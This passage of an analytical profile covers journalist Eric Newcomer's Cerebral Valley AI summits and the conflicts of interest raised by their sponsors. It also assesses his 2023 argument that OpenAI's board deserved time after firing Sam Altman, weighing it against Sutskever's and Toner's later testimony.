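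Newcomer's own best exchange on the subject was with Ghodsi, who said that researchers know how they built these models but not why they work. When Newcomer asked whether he found that terrifying, Ghodsi said he did, and used it to argue for open-source models, which outside researchers can download and study. He said banning them would leave a handful of companies to solve the problem in secret. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Khosla's objection, and Ghodsi's company had a commercial interest in open models. Two days later, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, who had dropped in on the speakers' dinner.

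By 2024 the heads of leading AI companies were arguing with their critics at the summit. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked Marc Andreessen's claim that governments shouldn't regulate AI because it is "just math" (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*). Amodei didn't think humanity was in immediate danger, but he objected to dismissing the risks that way.

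Much of the day's discussion was about whether AI progress was stalling. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told an audience of about 350 that pre-training, in which developers train a model on huge amounts of internet data, had "genuinely hit a wall," but that AI progress had not. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* repeated the latter claim in its headline, and progress has continued in the two years since. Ghodsi thought the question hardly mattered because ever-larger models were too expensive to be practical either way.

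A year later the mood was much more relaxed. *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025) found little concern about either an AI apocalypse or a market crash among the 300-plus people there. The speakers mostly wanted to talk about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They were talking less about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The mood reflected the guest list more than the risks, because Newcomer selects for founders and investors. Nearly all of them make money if AI keeps growing, and by 2025 they had products to sell.

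The London summit in June 2026 was less calm. According to Newcomer's *CVAI London*, the themes included fears of a bubble, shortages of computing power and optimism about Anthropic. Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere and Luciana Lixandru of the venture firm Sequoia both saw a business opportunity in European leaders' doubts about relying on others. The organizers also surveyed the audience anonymously, and respondents were probably franker than the speakers on stage.

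For the eighth summit, on November 12, 2026, Newcomer announced Dario Amodei, Ghodsi and Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks as the main speakers. He included Arora because he thought security was becoming central to the AI story. *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby* (Renbarger, 2026) added six more speakers, including Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic had already sent a speaker every year: Daniela Amodei in 2023, when the company was worth about $5 billion; her brother Dario in 2024; and its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, in 2025. By the time he announced Dario Amodei's return, Newcomer was calling Anthropic a "nearly trillion-dollar juggernaut."

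### What he reports himself

Much of Newcomer's AI journalism takes place on stage or draws on what was said there, but as in his earlier work, he asks who will make money and who will be left behind. At the first summit he asked Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora and sat on OpenAI's board, what would happen to Quora's own AI product if OpenAI kept a large lead. D'Angelo answered that he wouldn't be building it if he expected OpenAI to dominate everything. The question was pointed because D'Angelo had duties to both companies, and it mattered more by the end of the year.

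In November 2023 he asked Ghodsi and Rao whether they were trying to turn foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, into a commodity. The answer was a little of both: companies would pay for customized models, but any one model would be out of date within about a year. Newcomer returned to the point in one sentence of his 2026 announcement, a post selling tickets, where he wrote that Ghodsi had given up on building models in-house and was increasingly in the business of "commoditizing model companies." If so, Databricks has dropped much of the reason it gave for buying MosaicML, which specialized in building models from scratch.

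Other newsrooms have picked up news from the summit since the beginning. Bloomberg reported Mostaque's claim at the first summit that AI was not in a bubble, and Insider published its own three takeaways. *Fortune* covered Amodei's attack on Andreessen. When Newcomer reported Uber's losses, another newspaper had to find its own source to confirm them, whereas anyone in the summit audience can report what a chief executive chooses to say on stage. Newcomer deserves credit for inviting the speaker and sometimes for asking the question, but he has not disclosed anything the speaker wanted to hide.

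His colleagues now do much of the writing. Newcomer wrote the reports on both 2023 summits, with help from Tomio Geron on the first, but Renbarger, Weber and Dotan wrote the main report on the November 2025 summit. Newcomer's part in that summit included a session in which he, Child and Wilsterman tried to guess the audience's predictions about AI, according to Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI*.

### Can he cover the companies that pay him?

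Newcomer reports on an industry that supplies most of his income, and people from his sponsors often speak at his events. In the October 2026 announcement, Renbarger named Lin Qiao, the chief executive of Fireworks AI, as a speaker and thanked Fireworks AI as a sponsor. Kleiner Perkins sponsored the November 2025 summit, where its investor Ilya Fushman spoke. Index Ventures sponsored the November 2025 and November 2026 summits, and its partner Danny Rimer appeared in London between them. This doesn't prove that anyone bought a place on stage, since the firms worth interviewing often have money for sponsorship. Newcomer also owns a small stake in his co-host, Volley.

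A sponsor can get favorable coverage without asking for it. A reporter who needs a company's money next November has a reason to leave a damaging tip alone, and readers will never know about a story he didn't pursue. Speakers also have leverage over Newcomer, even if they pay nothing. Amodei helps sell tickets and can decline the next invitation. Newcomer, who now hosts dinners with venture firms, described this kind of pressure in his 2021 story about Andreessen Horowitz and its press dinners.

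He also benefits when the whole industry does well. In 2024 he told Business Insider that he was "cheering for a multi-billion dollar deal" at his next summit. He was half joking, as he had been when he challenged someone to raise $100 million at the first one, but he would lose sponsors and ticket buyers in a long AI investment slump. He is therefore likely to be somewhat slow to call a bubble, although he has given people who fear one a chance to say so at his summits.

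He answers such worries mostly by saying he is independent. In 2023 he wrote that he was "using my independence" to put on the summit. Owning the company outright frees him from a boss, but it does little to protect him from the people he writes about, who are also his customers. A version of his subscription page from when the newsletter cost $199 a year included an appeal to support "independent financial journalism" and a promise of fearless essays, but no explanation of how Newcomer handled stories about sponsors. A short written policy would help, as would a firmer division of labor, since Renbarger, who reports on startups, also wrote the post that thanked the sponsors and invited more companies to join them.

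Some of his practices reduce the risk. He names his sponsors publicly, so readers can compare the list with the coverage. He has enough sponsors that losing one wouldn't ruin him, and Konsella runs the business side, though Owens reports that the two men chose the early sponsors together. The newsletter has also kept publishing information that powerful firms would rather keep private, including Andreessen Horowitz's returns in 2025, but he had little access to that firm left to lose. An equally unwelcome story about Oracle, Kleiner Perkins or another regular sponsor would be better evidence that the money doesn't affect his judgment.

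## What did he argue when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The directors had a duty to the mission, and the independent ones held no shares.

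On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it hard for them to do their job. Investors and staff revolted, and he had his job back within five days.

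That weekend, Newcomer argued that the board shouldn't give in so quickly. He had covered Uber when its investors wanted the founder out, but OpenAI's investors wanted the chief executive back, and most of the directors resisting them had no money at stake.

### The post from the plane

Newcomer wrote his first post on the flight home to New York from his own summit. He reproduced the board's statement, said that nobody had publicly explained the full story, and asked readers for tips. Altman had come to the summit's speaker dinner on Wednesday night, where he spoke briefly with Newcomer and seemed to be in good spirits. D'Angelo, whom Newcomer had interviewed at the first summit, had dropped out of this one at the last minute. Newcomer also mentioned that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning, though the directors' later explanations were about honesty and oversight rather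 than spending.

Most of the background in the post came from Newcomer's June 2021 story *Odds and Ends*, which traced how Altman left Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises very young startups. Altman was its president until 2019. In March of that year, YC announced that he would become chairman. When it named Geoff Ralston as president, Altman wrote that he would remain an adviser, which quietly replaced the chairman plan. (Newcomer dated Ralston's appointment to March as well, but YC's spokeswoman put it in May.) Altman never became a formal adviser. In January 2020, a Wikipedia user changed his entry to say that he no longer had any affiliation with YC. Newcomer searched for the odd username and found an Instagram account belonging to Lindsay Amos, YC's director of communications. She confirmed that she had made the change and said the adviser plan had never moved forward.

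In 2021 Newcomer used Altman's departure from YC mainly to criticize YC. Some of its best-known figures were attacking the press, and he thought its own announcements about Altman were "strange, some might say duplicitous." In the footnotes he wrote that he didn't have the full story of why Altman left. He knew that some partners had resisted Altman's push into China, resented the time he spent on OpenAI and disliked how closely the public identified him with YC. But he added that YC's founders had supported Altman for years, which made it hard to call the departure a falling-out.

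The 2023 post added one new claim. A source had told him that YC asked Altman to leave because he was too often absent.

### The case for waiting

When Newcomer wrote his column, many people in Silicon Valley expected Altman to return within hours. Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* started from the reason a nonprofit board controls a company like OpenAI, which is so that somebody can act against the investors' wishes when the mission requires it. Altman had used this arrangement to win trust, telling Congress that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and that its mission drove its work. Newcomer thought that people who had accepted the board as a reason to trust OpenAI could hardly object when it used its power.

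His sources told him that some directors genuinely found Altman dishonest and unreliable, and thought they couldn't oversee a company whose chief executive they couldn't believe. He doubted that they were hiding any single scandal. This was the most important reporting in the column, because the board's statement had been so vague that many people assumed the directors had no real case.

Newcomer raised existential risk fairly cautiously. He wrote that the possibility of an AI catastrophe made any breakdown of trust at the top of OpenAI more dangerous, though he didn't predict that a catastrophe would happen. He noted that Sutskever seemed sincerely worried about it. He thought that if OpenAI was going to build artificial general intelligence, people should spend more than a weekend deciding who would lead the company.

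He also argued that the directors weren't the first to have doubts about Altman. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and others had left to found Anthropic because OpenAI's approach troubled them. YC had parted with Altman on worse terms than the public knew, and Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had broken with him too. Newcomer saw similarities between YC and OpenAI. At both, Altman had pursued outside projects, pushed for rapid expansion and become the face of the organization. He wrote that Altman seemed to have "an almost insatiable appetite" for power and influence.

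Newcomer made some large concessions in the column. He called Altman a gifted recruiter who had helped take OpenAI to a potential valuation of $86 billion. He said the board had "bungled" its public explanation and owed people a better one. He also saw that the firing could backfire if Altman started another company and took Brockman and much of the staff with him, which would leave the directors with an empty nonprofit and Altman with more power than before. Newcomer feared that this would discredit unusual structures for controlling AI companies.

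In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Casey Newton also asked whether the board had a point. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, linked to Newcomer's column and called it the most careful reading of the weekend's events so far.

### The case for bringing Altman back

Newcomer described the opposition to the firing. The investor Ron Conway called it a coup and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. Brian Chesky of Airbnb and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, whose companies had both gone through Y Combinator, spoke up for Altman. Dozens of supporters, including OpenAI employees, visited Altman's house in San Francisco. Microsoft was reportedly working with the investment firms Tiger Global and Thrive Capital to reinstate him. About 700 employees eventually threatened to resign.

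The investors had billions of dollars at stake, but there was also a serious argument for their side that didn't depend on money. Sutskever later testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors in a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this couldn't be consistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

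Toner was right in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI go well has no duty to preserve a company that is making it go badly. But destroying OpenAI would have helped the mission only if its researchers had gone on to do safer work elsewhere, and they were threatening to follow Altman. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner's answer would be correct, but that it was definitely wrong in November 2023. Newcomer agreed with Toner that the board could defy investors. But he also worried about the outcome the executives predicted, and his column's only suggestion for preventing it was to give the directors time.

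### What the directors had

Newcomer's reporting on the board's motives has held up well. In a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman always had an innocuous explanation when the directors raised a concern, and that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. After years of this, she said, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. Newcomer had attributed that view only to "some" of them.

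The board also had much more material than its statement suggested. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever recommended firing him. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

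Within days of the firing, Newcomer guessed that the decision had been "stewing for a while," although the popular view was that the board had acted on impulse. He pointed out that Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left the board in 2023, which gave the remaining members more voting power. Sutskever's deposition confirms Newcomer's guess. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it wasn't feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam."

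Sutskever and Toner gave similar accounts when Musk's case went to trial in 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covered Sutskever's testimony. Toner said in video testimony that the directors had acted on a pattern of behavior, with "no one single cause," much as Newcomer had reported. She described the pattern as a lack of candor and resistance to the board's oversight. Altman told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

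It is harder to say whether the directors were right about him. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive when the board fired Altman. Sutskever didn't interview the other people he named. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on an internal review involving GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed this. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

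Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors badly misjudged the staff, partly because senior executives had come to them with complaints about Altman. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return and said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

His testimony deserves some weight because he had a financial reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. He still owned a stake in the company that had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he had also founded a rival AI company, and Toner had lost her board seat and was defending her own decision. Their belief that Altman had lied doesn't prove that he did, but their accounts together make it very hard to argue that the board invented its complaint to cover some other motive.

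After Altman returned, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The review ended in 2024, and Altman rejoined the board. The blogger thezvi summarized the outcome as a finding of no wrongdoing by anyone. Even on that reading, the review doesn't refute Newcomer's argument, which was about confidence. Directors can reasonably lose confidence in a chief executive who has broken no law or company rule. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

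All this only partly supports Newcomer's request for more time. The directors had specific grievances they could have explained to the public. But if they had released the memo that weekend, Altman's defenders would soon have found that its author hadn't checked much of it. The directors needed the time before the firing, to interview witnesses and find out how the staff would react.

### The earlier breaks

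Newcomer's history of Altman's "fractious corporate breakups" has held up less well. The best example is Altman's departure from YC, because Newcomer had done original reporting on it. His source said that YC asked Altman to leave because he was absent too much. Paul Graham, who co-founded YC and chose Altman to run it, has since denied that YC removed him. Graham said that Altman could have stayed if he had found someone else to run OpenAI, according to Gruber (2026), a technology writer. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because if YC's partners told Altman that he couldn't do both jobs, one of them might remember asking him to leave while Graham remembered giving him a choice.

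Graham isn't a neutral witness. He and his wife, Jessica Livingston, are two of YC's four founding partners, and Gruber, citing someone who knows several OpenAI investors, reported that YC owns about 0.6% of OpenAI. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth more than $5 billion. Gruber also noticed that Graham denied firing Altman but didn't say that Altman was trustworthy.

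The apparent support for Newcomer in Sutskever's memo is hearsay and shouldn't count as a second source. Sutskever wrote that YC had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and turning people against each other, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap.

Even if Newcomer's source was right, being absent is different from being dishonest. The misleading announcements in 2019 came mainly from YC, as Newcomer himself had presented them in 2021. The story shows that Altman took on too much and that people around him were unhappy about it. It gives much less support to the charge that mattered in November 2023, that he misled the people who were supposed to oversee him.

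The departure of Anthropic's founders was more relevant because safety was part of the disagreement. Newcomer asked "what (or who)" had worried them so much and pointed mainly to Altman. The deposition also describes a power struggle inside OpenAI. According to Sutskever's memo, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman wouldn't take a firm position. Sutskever blamed Altman for not saying no, but he also thought Amodei's conditions were unfair. By that account, Amodei wanted more control as well as more caution.

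Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the firing, probably on Saturday, the directors discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about the proposal. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the directors, and said he himself was very unhappy about it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. Newcomer was citing Anthropic's founders as earlier critics of Altman at about the same time as they were discussing whether to take over his company. Nothing in the column suggests that Newcomer knew about the talks. They don't make the founders' original complaints false, but knowing about them would have changed how people read the column.

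Musk is the weakest example, and Newcomer gave him only a sentence. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, so their quarrel is little evidence of which of them people should trust. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, had suggested that control might pass to his children if he died, and had repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb the company. As a defendant, Altman had a strong motive to make Musk look bad, but Sutskever, who had less reason to, also said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive."

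### Control of OpenAI since then

Altman briefly seemed likely to rebuild elsewhere, as Newcomer had feared, when Microsoft offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow him. Instead, he returned to OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The directors had tried to limit his power, but their attempt showed how hard it was to remove him.

Newcomer was still following the story in the fall of 2024, when OpenAI was raising money from SoftBank and others. In *Listen*, the introduction to an episode of their podcast, he and Renbarger called Altman the company's "strongman" and wrote that his ability to raise huge sums had strengthened his position even as his former lieutenants kept leaving. They also asked whether OpenAI might turn out like Uber, where investors did well in the end despite the turmoil inside the company. The comparison was a natural one for Newcomer, but it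 leaves out the question of board control he had pressed in 2023, since investors can make a great deal of money from a company whose board has failed to control it.

The nonprofit board still exists, and in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Newcomer had complained in 2023 that OpenAI used its board as a reason for people to trust it. Christiano, as a member of that board, asked the public to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders could verify.

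The same 2024 podcast episode covered Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The introduction previews a discussion of what the veto meant for business, without supporting or opposing the bill. Newcomer's defense of OpenAI's board doesn't show whether he supported the bill either, because a person can want directors to restrain an AI company and still think a particular state law is a bad way to do it.
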